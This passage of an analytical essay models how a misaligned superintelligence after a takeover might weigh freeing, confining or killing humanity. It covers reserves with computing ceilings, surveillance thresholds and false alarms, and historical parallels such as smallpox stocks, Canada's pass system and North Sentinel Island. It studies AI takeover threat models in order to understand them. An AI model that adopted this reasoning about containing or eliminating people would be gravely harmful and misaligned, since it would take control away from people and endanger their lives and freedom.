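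In the condition for killing, the right-hand side is the AI's net loss from keeping people under guard. The left-hand side is the safety it gains by sparing them, which is negative if killing is the safer policy. Because λ multiplies only the chances of ruin, the net loss matters less as the AI becomes more cautious. A very cautious AI picks whichever policy seems less likely to ruin it. The cold AI thinks killing is five times as dangerous as containment, so its caution protects people. The fond AI thinks containment is twice as dangerous as killing, so it spares people only while its fondness for them outweighs its concern about the extra risk.

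Caution makes no difference if both considerations favour the same choice. If the fond AI thought killing as dangerous as the cold AI does, it would contain people at every λ. If the cold AI thought killing as safe as the fond AI does, it would always kill.

The fond AI may leave people free when they would be hardly more dangerous free than contained. Suppose its lead has grown so large that p_F is only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, with everything else unchanged. It then leaves people free if its caution, λ, is below 2, contains them if λ is between 2 and 18, and kills them if λ is above 18.

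### What could make killing a mistake

Killing everyone is the one policy that an AI could not reverse. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that somebody can develop now or leave alone until more is known about its worth. The development cannot be undone. They showed that losing the later choice is a reason against developing now, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Option value is what the decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible step.

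The same reasoning can lead an AI to spare people whom it expects to be worthless. Suppose a risk-neutral AI sees a one-in-fifty chance that humans will turn out, a century from now, to be worth 75 billionths of everything it values, perhaps because visitors will trade for them, and otherwise they will be worth nothing. To keep them, it must give up one billionth during the first century and another billionth over all later ages. If the AI had to make a final decision now, it would kill them, because the expected benefit of 1.5 billionths is less than the 2 billionths it would give up. But it can contain them for a century and then decide. It would then give up the first billionth for certain and the second only if people had proved valuable. The AI therefore contains them, because this has an expected gain of 0.48 billionths, while killing them at once would gain it nothing.

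This protection is weak, because in forty-nine cases out of fifty the AI kills the residents when the century ends. Waiting is worthwhile to the AI only because it can still kill them later. If its main loss comes from an early delay, as Greenblatt thinks, the AI could lose both billionths in the first century. Waiting would then save it nothing, and it would kill everyone immediately.

Letting people go may be as irreversible as killing them, since they might build a rival that the AI could not get rid of. An AI that contains people can still release them if it learns that they are harmless, or kill them if it learns that they are not. An AI that expects to learn a lot soon therefore has a reason to begin with containment.

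Losing a bargain with visitors would be a modest loss that counts towards b in the model. q is large only if killing people carries a real chance of ruin. The most obvious source of that risk is a powerful observer, such as an alien civilisation or someone running a simulation, who would punish the AI for destroying its makers. The observer would have to exist, meet the AI, mind what it had done, and be able and willing to ruin it. If the AI put the chance of a meeting at one in a thousand, the chance that an observer it met would mind at one in a thousand, and the chance that an observer who minded would ruin it at one in two thousand, q would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the cold AI's figure.

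An observer might also object to captivity or favour ruthless AIs, which would make containment more dangerous. The AI's choice depends only on the difference between that danger and the danger of killing people. An AI that had no idea what observers want might conclude that these possibilities cancel out, and q would then give people hardly any protection.

Killing people could also ruin an AI's plans by destroying information it later needs. An AI trained to win human approval might kill its makers, then reinterpret its goal and conclude that only a living person's approval counts. By then it would have destroyed the people who could give that approval. It could scan people's brains first as a safeguard, but the scans would lack anything it hadn't thought to record.

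### The virus that nobody has destroyed

Governments have faced a similar decision over smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, and it remains the only human disease ever eradicated. Live samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, are still kept in freezers at two guarded laboratories, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Siberia. Officials can keep the samples under guard at some risk of escape, or destroy them and give up whatever they might have learned from them.

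Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov (2022), in *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, recount the debate over whether to destroy the smallpox virus. Seventy-five laboratories held samples in 1975, but only two did by 1984. In 1986 a WHO committee considered what to do with the remaining stocks. Because destruction "could be irrevocable", a member consulted some 60 virologists in 21 countries, and only five wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. The committee concluded that copies of the virus's DNA, stored in harmless form in bacteria, would be enough for future work, and in 1990 it set a deadline of December 1993. By then researchers had sequenced the full genome, but virologists still disagreed about destroying the virus. The committee postponed destruction in 1994, and two years later the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, moved the date to June 1999, which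 also passed without the virus being destroyed.

Those who want to keep the smallpox virus rely heavily on the argument that destroying it is irreversible. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, points out that variola can alter the human immune response in ways scientists have barely begun to understand. He writes that nobody knows whether future research will need the intact virus, but destruction would leave the door to such research "forever and irreversibly shut". He thinks a theft or accident at the official stores is extremely unlikely, and that destroying them would give only an illusion of safety because laboratories can now recreate a smallpox-like virus.

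Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov also consider destruction pointless, because the virus may survive elsewhere. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes sixteen old vials that staff at a US government facility found in 2014, six of which contained live variola. Scientists sequenced the samples, found a previously unknown strain, and then destroyed them all in front of witnesses. The discovery showed that destroying the official stocks might not get rid of the virus. It also showed how much information can be lost with a sample, because if staff had destroyed the vials immediately, nobody would have sequenced the unknown strain.

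On the other side, Lane (2011), in *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, argues that the research which justified keeping the virus is largely complete. Hostile states might use the American and Russian stocks to excuse their own weapons programmes. If the two countries destroyed them, the world would know that any new case of smallpox was deliberate. Asher notes that a 2010 review for the WHO found no essential public health purpose in keeping the virus. Lane agrees with Weinstein that a well-equipped laboratory could rebuild it, but concludes that destroying it is therefore less final and scientists would lose less by doing so. This has not settled the dispute, because the ability to rebuild the virus also means that destruction removes less of the danger.

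Those who favour keeping the stocks have prevailed so far. In 2011 the World Health Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, but it set no date. In 2018 most members of the WHO's advisory committee thought that live virus was still needed to develop further antiviral drugs, though most did not think it was needed for safer vaccines beyond the studies already approved. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly endorsed continued retention in 2024 and plans a review in 2029 or sooner. A progress report by the WHO (2025) records only that member states thought research should continue. WHO teams inspect each site about every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists a visit to VECTOR in November 2025, and the WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction when it inspected the CDC laboratory that spring.

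The parallel with a captive humanity is closest on the question of substitutes. The 1986 committee thought cloned DNA could replace live virus, much as an AI might think brain scans could replace living people. Those who doubted the committee could not name what a later researcher would need, but that did not settle the matter. Scientists also keep the virus partly to develop antivirals in case of an outbreak from some other source. An AI might likewise keep people partly to learn what a rival built by hidden survivors, or by similar creatures elsewhere, would be like.

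But a virus can't study its guards, as human captives could, and a smallpox escape would not mean total ruin, since the WHO's 2019 report estimates that the world's stockpiles hold 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine. The delays in destroying the virus stocks are also weak evidence that decision-makers are swayed by option value. Member states have had to look for consensus, which makes doing nothing the easy course, and some of the keenest defenders of the stocks work with the virus, as Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov do at VECTOR. A singleton would need no consensus and could destroy its captives as soon as it decided to.

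### Other ways of being cautious

The model treats caution as extra weight on total loss, but a cautious AI might instead judge each policy only by its worst possible result. This rule gives no answer here, because the worst result of all three policies is equally ruinous. The AI would have to rule out some dangers as impossible before it could choose, so its choice would depend on which dangers it thought possible, not on how small it thought their probabilities were. If it were certain that no observer would ever punish it, it would kill everyone. If it were certain that its fence would hold, but not that it would go unpunished, it would contain people.

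An AI might instead set a ceiling on the chance of ruin and choose whichever policy it prefers among those below it. With a ceiling of one in a billion, the cold AI could either contain people or kill them, and it kills them because that takes fewer resources. With a ceiling of one in five billion, only containment is safe enough. The fond AI could choose either policy at one in five billion, and it contains people because it gains from their survival. At one in fifteen billion, containment is too risky, so it kills them. These results follow the same pattern as the model. With a ceiling of two in a million, the fond AI would set people free, because it would save the resources needed to guard them and ignore any danger below the ceiling.

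Aversion to unknown odds favours containment more. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one whose odds they must guess, even when their best guess matches the known odds. An AI with this attitude might estimate a range for the probability of each danger and plan for the highest value. It could study the danger from its captives by staging escapes, testing its monitors and watching what people try, but it couldn't run such tests on aliens it has never met. Suppose the fond AI, with a λ of 100, thinks p_C could be as high as 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and q as high as 5 × 10⁻⁹. Containment then has a loss of about 19 billionths, and killing has a loss of 500 billionths. The AI would have killed everyone if it had used its best guesses, but it contains them when it plans for the highest values.

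This argument depends on the AI knowing its prisoners better than it knows the universe, which might not be true soon after a takeover. Clever prisoners could find an escape route that its tests had missed. If it killed them, the only remaining risk of surprise would come from whoever cared about them. If the AI were more uncertain about human ingenuity than about the universe, the same caution would favour killing.

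### Risk attitudes in current models

Researchers have begun to measure how today's language models handle risk. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the models' choices between gambles and sure payments mostly followed the average payoff. When the averages were equal, most models took the sure payment, and they showed only weak and inconsistent aversion to losses. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found GPT and Gemini more risk-averse than people, and Claude and DeepSeek strongly risk-seeking. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of utility function as the model above. Two versions of ChatGPT predicted that survey participants in four cities would choose more cautiously than they did, but a model's predictions about people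 may differ from its own preferences. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how risky a model thinks a situation is from how readily it acts, and reports stable attitudes in some models. But *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) shows that researchers can steer these attitudes, so a later developer, or an AI that redesigned itself, might change them. None of these experiments involved a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. Even an exact value of λ for a future superintelligence would not reveal whether it would spare people, because the cold AI and the fond AI respond to caution in opposite ways.

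### Whether anyone could estimate such small chances

The examples depend on the difference between chances of one in two billion and one in twenty billion. Past events could not provide such figures, because no AI has ever contained or killed its makers. A superintelligence would reason better than people do, but it would have no more past cases to work from.

The objection barely weakens the argument against leaving people free. The AI needs to know only that the added danger from free people outweighs the extra resources needed to contain them. In the examples, it could overestimate p_F a thousandfold and still be right to contain them. The margin is much smaller if Christiano's far lower estimate of the danger from humans is right.

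The choice between containment and killing is far more fragile, since it can depend on which of two tiny probabilities is larger. An AI should also allow for mistakes in its own reasoning. It cannot trust an estimate of one in ten billion unless the argument behind it is about that reliable. Suppose it therefore raises both p_C and q to around one in a million to cover unnoticed errors. If it still thinks one of them is a tenth larger than the other, the difference is 100 billionths, about ninety times what the cold AI would spend to keep people under guard. The expense of guarding people and any fondness for them then hardly matter, and even a risk-neutral AI chooses whichever policy seems less likely to ruin it, though it might have only a vague reason for thinking so.

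An AI could also refuse to act on chances that it cannot estimate. If it treated every chance below one in 100,000 as zero, all the dangers in the examples would disappear. The AI's loss would be k − b under freedom, k + s − b under containment, and zero if it killed everyone. Containment would always be worse than freedom because the fence adds a loss of s. The fond AI would let people go, the cold AI would kill them, and neither would build a reserve.

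## Reserves: limiting where people live and what they can build

A reserve requires less understanding of human minds than surveillance or alteration does, so an AI that had just taken power might start with one. Published descriptions give few details of how a reserve would run, so we have to infer them from what the AI would be trying to prevent, which is mainly the building of a rival superintelligence.

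### The parts of a reserve

The fence around the town of ten thousand people separates residents from equipment outside. The AI might also clear a wide strip of land around the town so that anything moving there is easy to see. The sea around an island, or the vacuum around a space habitat, would largely replace both the fence and the cleared strip.

Supplies come through a gate, where the AI decides what may enter. Advanced computer chips are the easiest to refuse, because residents can live without them and would need a large industry to make their own. The AI can't refuse energy, since people need heat and light, but it can ration power from a plant outside. Materials are harder to control because ordinary goods have many uses, and a workshop that mends ploughs can also make parts for a better workshop. The AI could keep out textbooks, but the first residents would bring what they already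 knew. It would also have to control what left the town, since residents with a strong radio might contact a rival from elsewhere.

Limiting the population would also limit technology. A chip industry needs experts in optics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other trades, and ten thousand people who also have to farm, teach and nurse could not staff them all. Ten separate towns of a thousand people would be safer for the AI than one town of ten thousand, because experts in different fields might never meet. To enforce the limit, the AI would have to control births or move people out.

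The AI might prefer to deliver food and medicine rather than let residents run the chemical plants that make fertiliser and drugs. It could also control residents by stopping deliveries when somebody broke a rule. But residents who had forgotten how to feed themselves would starve if the deliveries failed. A milder form of this problem already exists in India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands. Manish Chandi, who spent decades working with tribal communities there, argues in Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that misinformed welfare policies undermine the communities' self-sufficiency.

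How quickly and forcefully the AI responded to a breach would depend on how close the breach brought residents to building a rival AI. If a resident climbed the fence and found nothing useful outside, the AI could bring him back at any time. If somebody smuggled in a chip, the AI would have to find it before residents collected enough chips to build a rival. Once they had a working rival, the AI might have to destroy the town. Restricting computing would give the AI more time to respond, because residents would need longer to build a rival.

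### Why the ceiling on computing matters more than the fence

A technology ceiling is a limit on the most advanced equipment that residents may own or make. Suppose, with figures chosen for illustration, that creating a dangerous rival takes C = 10²⁶ calculations. If residents have n chips and each performs r calculations a second, the work takes

t = C / (n × r)

seconds. An advanced chip in this example performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a simple one, of the kind that might run a hearing aid, performs 10⁸.

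| Equipment in the town | Time to create a rival |
|---|---|
| 10,000 advanced chips | About 4 months |
| 100 advanced chips | About 32 years |
| 1 advanced chip | About 3,200 years |
| 100,000 simple chips | About 320,000 years |

The formula does not include the fence. Ten thousand chips would fit in one building, and fencing in the builders there would not delay their work. If they succeeded, the rival might take over machines outside the fence. People free to roam a whole continent with no chips on it would be no closer to building a rival than people in the town. The fence matters if there is something to steal outside, such as an abandoned data centre or the AI's own hardware. It also makes the ceiling easier to enforce, because the AI has less ground to search.

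The ceiling could allow some electronics. In the last row of the table, every resident has ten simple devices, and even all of them together would be nearly useless for building a rival. The AI could, for example, deliver finished hearing aids while forbidding residents to build a factory that makes them.

Rationing electricity would be a poor substitute for controlling chips. If an advanced chip needs a kilowatt, ten thousand chips draw ten megawatts, as much as a town of ten thousand people would use with one kilowatt each for heating, cooking and light. A hundred chips would need only 100 kilowatts, which the builders could disguise as the electricity used by a bakery's ovens. With so few chips the work would take 32 years, but people in a permanent reserve could pass it on to their children.

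C is the most uncertain quantity. If residents found a method that needed only a thousandth as many calculations, a hundred advanced chips could create the rival in 12 days. They could look for such methods with pencil and paper, so the AI might also have to forbid parts of mathematics and computer science, or it could set the ceiling low enough to leave a wide margin. The simple chips would still need about 320 years after a thousandfold improvement in method, but only four months after a millionfold one.

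Banning chips would also mean banning the industries needed to make them, including silicon purification, precision optics, lasers and high-vacuum equipment. Limiting residents to the technology of 1930 would not by itself stop further progress, because engineers who started with the tools of that period made the first transistor in 1947. Residents who knew where this work led would make fewer false starts than those engineers did.

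People might create a rival without silicon, by growing computing tissue from nerve cells or engineering children far more intelligent than themselves, so the AI would have reason to restrict genetics and parts of reproductive medicine. If it also feared sabotage or contact with a rival in space, it would restrict nuclear engineering, explosives, rockets and powerful radios too. Medicine would suffer badly, because modern scanners need computers to form their images, and a laboratory that can make vaccines has much of the equipment for altering cells. The AI could treat patients itself, but every science it banned would add to what it had to provide.

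The AI could limit what residents can build with a list of banned things or a list of permitted ones. A list of permitted things is safer for the AI, since residents might invent something it had not thought to ban. But under that list, a resident who designed a better loom would need approval to build it.

### A shelter, a sanctuary and a biological backup

Greenblatt's shelter on a ruined Earth would hardly need a fence, because nobody could live outside it. The residents would depend on the AI's machines for air, water and food.

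The notes published by Redwood Research include an option that needs even fewer resources, in which the AI scans people's brains and runs them as software. Greenblatt guesses that this might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. He counts it as death for anyone who would object on reflection. Such a reserve would need almost no land, and the AI would control everything its residents saw. But they would live inside a computer, which a reserve is meant to keep away from people, so the AI would have to be sure that they could not interfere with the machine running them.

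Some writers base their hopes for a reserve on an AI's restraint. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares humanity to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which people would probably save if doing so were "trivially cheap and completely safe". A reserve would have to meet both conditions, and extra guards would make it safer but require more resources. *Sanctuary for Humans* expects an AI with only a little kindness to let humanity survive, but not to let it keep control of the future. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the comparison with nature conservation a kind of wishful thinking, and point out that the human drive to protect nature is inconsistent.

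funnyfranco (2025), in *Living with AGI*, a forum essay signed A. Nobody, gives the AI a practical reason to keep a reserve. A solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a worldwide malfunction might disable its machines but leave human bodies unharmed. The AI therefore keeps a small population of caretakers who can repair its systems after a disaster. It keeps their numbers to a minimum, since each extra person uses resources and adds another source of unpredictable behaviour. It also makes them comfortable, so that they will want to restore the machines that feed them.

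Controlling births is the weak point of a plan to keep people in reserves. The AI might allow births by lottery, grant them as a reward for good service or use artificial wombs. Any of these could provoke resistance, because people want children and have resisted earlier attempts to control reproduction, such as forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

The essay also contains strong objections to its own scenario. The AI could almost certainly design machines to do the caretakers' work, so people would at best be an additional safeguard. The AI might also not tolerate even a tiny risk of rebellion. A. Nobody presents the scenario as a thought experiment and does not expect humanity to survive.

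A reader of the essay replied that sealed, redundant machines would be a more reliable backup than a human society. The reader also noticed that the AI wants caretakers who can improvise in an emergency, but that training them more thoroughly to obey may make them less able to do so. The reader suggested keeping several separate groups with different degrees of autonomy, so that one failure or uprising would not destroy the whole backup.

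The technology ceiling conflicts with keeping people as caretakers for the AI. People who can restart a superintelligence must understand computers and have tools to repair them, so the caretakers would need much of the knowledge that a reserve is supposed to suppress. They would also be needed only when the AI had stopped working, when it could not watch them and could do little to stop them. They might leave it switched off or use the parts to build something else. Comfort gives them a reason to restore it, but the AI would still be relying on their loyalty.

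### Two human precedents

Canada used reserves to confine people after the North-West Resistance of 1885, an armed uprising by Métis and First Nations people on the prairies. That summer Hayter Reed, the assistant Indian commissioner, proposed that no "rebel Indians" should leave their reserves without a pass signed by an official. According to Barron's *The Indian Pass System in the Canadian West, 1882-1935*, Reed started using passes before the prime minister, John A. Macdonald, approved them. Reed admitted that the system had almost no legal basis. Macdonald wanted passes for loyal communities too, but he noted that officials could not punish people for leaving and should not insist on passes if people resisted by citing their treaty rights.

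In 1886 the Canadian government sent books of passes to its Indian agents, the officials in charge of the reserves. A person had to tell the agent where they wanted to go, and the agent decided whether and when they could leave and when they had to return, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Introduction of Pass System*. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Pass System in Canada* notes that applicants might travel a long way to the agent's house and find him away. Police took people without passes back to their reserves, and officials sometimes withheld their rations.

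Officials also controlled much of life on the reserves. Farmers needed a permit to sell their produce, which could spoil while they waited. From 1889 to 1897, the Peasant Farm Policy prohibited Indigenous farmers from using mechanised equipment. This was a kind of technology ceiling, although The Canadian Encyclopedia links it to a preference for White farmers rather than to fear of what the machines could do. Agents had instructions to give parents at most one pass every three months to visit their children at industrial schools, unless a child fell ill.

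From the start of the pass system, many people left their reserves without a pass. When a patrol made a group of Sarcee people leave Calgary in 1896, the group came back. In 1892 judges and government lawyers told the police that the system was illegal, and in May 1893 the police commissioner ordered his men to stop returning people without legal grounds. Reed complained that people might have remained ignorant of their rights for some time if the order had been kept quiet. He also accepted that agents must often issue passes to people who would leave anyway, to keep an appearance of control and know where they went, so the passes came to be used for monitoring people instead of confining them.

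Barron found evidence of passes in some areas until the mid-1930s, though he thinks the system was by then much weaker than the original. The Canadian Encyclopedia says officials phased passes out in the 1930s, with some signs of enforcement in isolated areas into the early 1940s. Barron also concludes that the passes never became as repressive as their designers intended, whereas the encyclopedia emphasises lasting damage to incomes, ceremonies and families. Both can be right, because a rule that many people evade can still hurt those who are afraid to break it.

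On North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, the restriction applies to outsiders. *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* lets officials declare tribal land a reserved area and require outsiders to have a pass to enter. An intruder risks a year in prison, a fine of 1,000 rupees or both. A notice of April 1957 lists North Sentinel among these areas. In NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years*, an Indian minister says the reserve covers the island and five kilometres of sea around it, and calls the policy "eyes-on and hands-off".

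The islanders, known as the Sentinelese, hunt, gather and fight off visitors. EBSCO records the deaths of two fishermen whose boat drifted onto the island in 2006, and of the American missionary John Chau in 2018. Isolation protects the islanders from disease as well as from people. The campaign group Survival International, cited in Adevărul's *Avertismentul antropologului care a contactat un trib izolat din India*, says outside contact reduced the populations of the Andaman peoples by up to 99 per cent.

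The zone isn't secure. In 2025 an American tourist landed on the island, left a coconut and a can of fizzy drink, and posted a video. DW reports that he crossed about 35 kilometres of open sea in an inflatable motorboat. The anthropologist Anstice Justin, who took part in official contact missions between 1986 and 2004, says in Boursorama's *Inde* (2026) that strict isolation is no longer tenable and that organised contact would better protect the islanders from intruders. Survival International replies that the islanders have made it clear they do not want contact.

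| | Canada's pass system | North Sentinel Island |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a pass | Residents who want to leave | Outsiders who want to enter |
| Main purpose | To prevent an uprising, and later to assimilate people | To protect the islanders |
| Legal basis | None | The 1956 regulation |
| Life inside | Officials control rations, farm sales and many ceremonies | The islanders run it themselves |
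| Who guards the border | Police and Indian agents | Police, coast guard and the islanders |

Both cases show that a border alone does not determine how free people are within it. The borders of Canada's reserves were weak and people often crossed them, but officials interfered with their farming, worship and family life. India patrols the waters around North Sentinel but leaves the people on the island alone.

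Neither precedent closely matches a reserve run by a superintelligence. Canada's police doubted that they had the right to enforce the passes, few spoke enough Blackfoot to be understood, and they feared what would happen if people resisted. An AI would have none of these difficulties. Canada also meant to absorb First Nations people into settler society eventually, while an AI that feared its captives would have no reason to integrate them.

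North Sentinel Island is a poor model for a reserve run by an AI. India can leave the islanders alone because their bows and canoes don't threaten it and they have never had a computer industry to rebuild. Engineers who survived a takeover would be far more dangerous to an AI. It might try to keep only people with no technical training, but even they would know that computers were possible. The islanders also want to be left alone, whereas most survivors would remember the wider world and be held against their will.

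### Weak points from the AI's side

Residents would lose some of the knowledge they brought into a reserve, because engineers would grow old and their students would have no machines to practise on. But a retired engineer could still teach a grandchild the principles of a transistor by drawing in the sand. Even if the details were lost, a story that people once built thinking machines might survive and encourage somebody to try again. The AI would therefore have to keep limiting what residents could build long after the last engineer had died.

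The AI also can't see much of a reserve it leaves alone. In the 2001 census, officials counted the Sentinelese from a distance and recorded 39 people, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs (2005). Later estimates run from 50 to 150. Key Biodiversity Areas' *North and South Sentinel* notes that nobody has studied the island's wildlife either, because the islanders have kept outsiders away. A superintelligence would have better instruments than the census officials did, but it could still miss a workshop under a hill if it watched only from above. Unless it watched people closely inside the reserve, it would have to assume that they might put anything it let in to the worst possible use.

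Finally, the AI might want the land for something else. India's 1957 notice reserving the Nicobar Islands left out an airfield and two ports, and the 1956 regulation lets officials redraw a reserve's limits or allot unoccupied land in it to outsiders in the public interest. India has begun a huge development on Great Nicobar, one of the islands on the 1957 list, with a port, an airport and housing. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* discusses a scenario in which industry takes large areas even without an AI takeover. By 2036, people live in tall complexes surrounded by nature while robots work in industrial zones beside gigantic strip mines. An AI with no human owners could move a reserve to land it did not yet need, but each move would give residents a chance to escape or hide equipment, and the AI's industry might eventually expand to the new site too.

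## Surveillance: stopping dangerous acts before they happen

A reserve works by keeping dangerous equipment away from people, which is hard when they need the same equipment for ordinary life. Monitoring lets them keep it, provided the AI can predict who will misuse it and intervene in time.

How hard it is to stop a dangerous project in advance depends largely on how long the project takes. Suppose a group needs two years and ten thousand chips to build a rival superintelligence. If the AI notices after six months and can reach the group within an hour, it has about a year and a half to find out who else is involved before it has to act. If one person could build the same thing in an afternoon on a home computer, the AI would have to know what that person intended by about the time they started.

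### Bostrom's freedom tag

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a detailed design for such a system, though he was considering how humans might prevent a catastrophe caused by other humans, not rule by an AI. He worries that somebody will discover an easy way to cause mass destruction. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not remove every window and battery from the world. Threatening punishment would not be enough either, because some people would destroy a city even if they expected to suffer greatly for it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. The police would therefore have to stop each attack during its preparation.

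In the system he imagines, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and activities. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest. Wearers can take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles.

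The tag builds on existing devices, such as police body cameras and the ankle tags that several countries use as an alternative to prison. Encryption would not hide much from it, since its cameras would see whatever the wearer typed or read on a screen. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

If the price of monitoring one person for a year falls to around $140, he writes, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. At that price, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons. A superintelligence would not need the human officers, and it could hide its sensors in walls and street lamps instead of making people wear them round their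 necks.

### Objections, and how they change under an AI

Whoever controls the tags could use them against the people wearing them. Bostrom accepts that even an unused system would carry this risk, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests dividing control among several independent parties, who would all have to agree before the system could operate, and showing officials only what they legitimately need. He also thinks people might become more guarded and conventional if they believe everything they do is recorded.

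In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups. He also warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, people would give up their privacy to prevent a danger that may never arise.

Other critics treat the tag as a recommendation. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that people often misread Bostrom on this point, since he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology exists. Bostrom leaves open whether one does, and whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers. He says he discusses the dangers only briefly because they are already well known.

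His safeguards protect the people wearing the tags from the people watching them. A misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to adopt these safeguards, and defeated humans could not make it do so.

The public would also side against the AI. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, so neighbours would usually want the police to succeed. But many people living under an AI might welcome a rival superintelligence, and they could hide a plotter or lend him their computers. The share of people willing to help a plotter might then be one in a hundred instead of one in a million.

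Surveillance could nevertheless help people survive. In a note, Bostrom imagines a ruler whose AI police can suppress any resistance and whose robots can replace human workers. This ruler could kill much of the population without causing a revolt or economic collapse, but would have less reason to, because the police would keep the ruler in power anyway. Similarly, the better a superintelligence could watch people, the less danger it would face from leaving them alive.

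### How likely is too likely

Suppose the AI has estimated the probability that a particular person is dangerous. It can make two kinds of mistake. Let c_F be what it loses by restraining a harmless person, and c_M what it loses on average by leaving a dangerous person alone. If the person has a probability p of being dangerous, restraint has an expected loss of (1 − p)c_F and leaving them alone has an expected loss of pc_M. The AI does better to restrain them if pc_M is greater than (1 − p)c_F, which means that

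p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If failing to stop a dangerous person is as bad as restraining a harmless one, the AI restrains anyone who is more likely than not to be dangerous. If failing to stop a dangerous person is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Bostrom imagines governments using the same threshold to lock up people who might attempt to destroy a city. Among people exactly at that threshold, there would be on average 99 innocent people for every plotter. He expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

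An AI might set the threshold much lower. If a miss is a billion times worse than a wrong restraint, the AI restrains anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above roughly one in a billion. A cautious AI puts extra weight on total loss, which increases c_M and lowers the threshold further.

c_F includes the resources needed to restrain somebody, the work that person would have done, and any value the AI places on their liberty. An AI that is indifferent to liberty loses only the resources and the work, and both could be tiny for a superintelligence with plenty of robots. As c_F approaches zero, so does the threshold. The AI then needs strong evidence that a person is harmless before it will leave them free.

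### False alarms among eight billion people

Suppose one person in 10 million is dangerous, or 800 people among eight billion. The AI's monitors flag all 800, but they also flag one harmless person in 10,000, or about 800,000 people. If the AI restrains everyone flagged, then without further evidence each person it holds has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous. A government that required at least a 1 per cent chance to hold someone would release them all, including the 800, while an AI that required only a one-in-a-billion chance would keep them all.

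The number of harmless people restrained falls in proportion to the false-alarm rate. The table assumes that the monitors still identify all 800 dangerous people.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless people restrained | Chance that a restrained person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 99% |

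These figures cover a single judgement about each person, but a surveillance system would judge people repeatedly. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless people each day, and each day's errors were independent, it would flag about two-thirds of harmless people at least once in thirty years. If the AI confined everyone flagged and never released them, most of humanity would end up confined.

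For the AI, missing a dangerous person is far worse than restraining a harmless one. If it is a billion times worse, restraining all eight billion people is as bad as missing eight dangerous ones. The AI then prefers monitoring to confining everyone only if the monitors miss fewer than about eight of the 800 dangerous people, or 1 per cent. If the AI's loss from a wrong restraint were a thousand times smaller, the monitors could miss no more than one dangerous person in 100,000. An AI that places almost no value on liberty would therefore replace targeted surveillance with general confinement unless its predictions were nearly perfect.

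This calculation favours confinement too much, because it assumes confined people can do no harm. If one dangerous person in a hundred could still build a rival while confined, confinement would be no safer than monitors that missed one in a hundred.

The AI could also respond in stages. Asking somebody to explain a purchase does much less harm than imprisoning them, so it makes sense at a much lower level of suspicion. And if a dangerous project would take a long time, the AI can wait for signs that it has begun. A student who hates the AI and is good at computing might have a one-in-a-million chance of someday trying to build a rival. If building one takes ten thousand chips, the AI can wait to see whether she starts collecting them, and most people like her never will.

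The threshold therefore matters most at the last moment when the AI can still stop the project safely, by which time it may know much more. Bostrom likewise says that prevention depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can tell them apart from harmless activity. The AI can leave nearly everyone free if a rival takes years and a warehouse full of equipment to build. But if someone could build one in an afternoon, the AI has to judge people by their character and opinions, and many more will look dangerous.

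### What limits prediction

Better sensors and a better understanding of minds could reduce both false alarms and misses. Without such improvements, the AI can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. Since misses are much worse for it, it would accept a great many false alarms.

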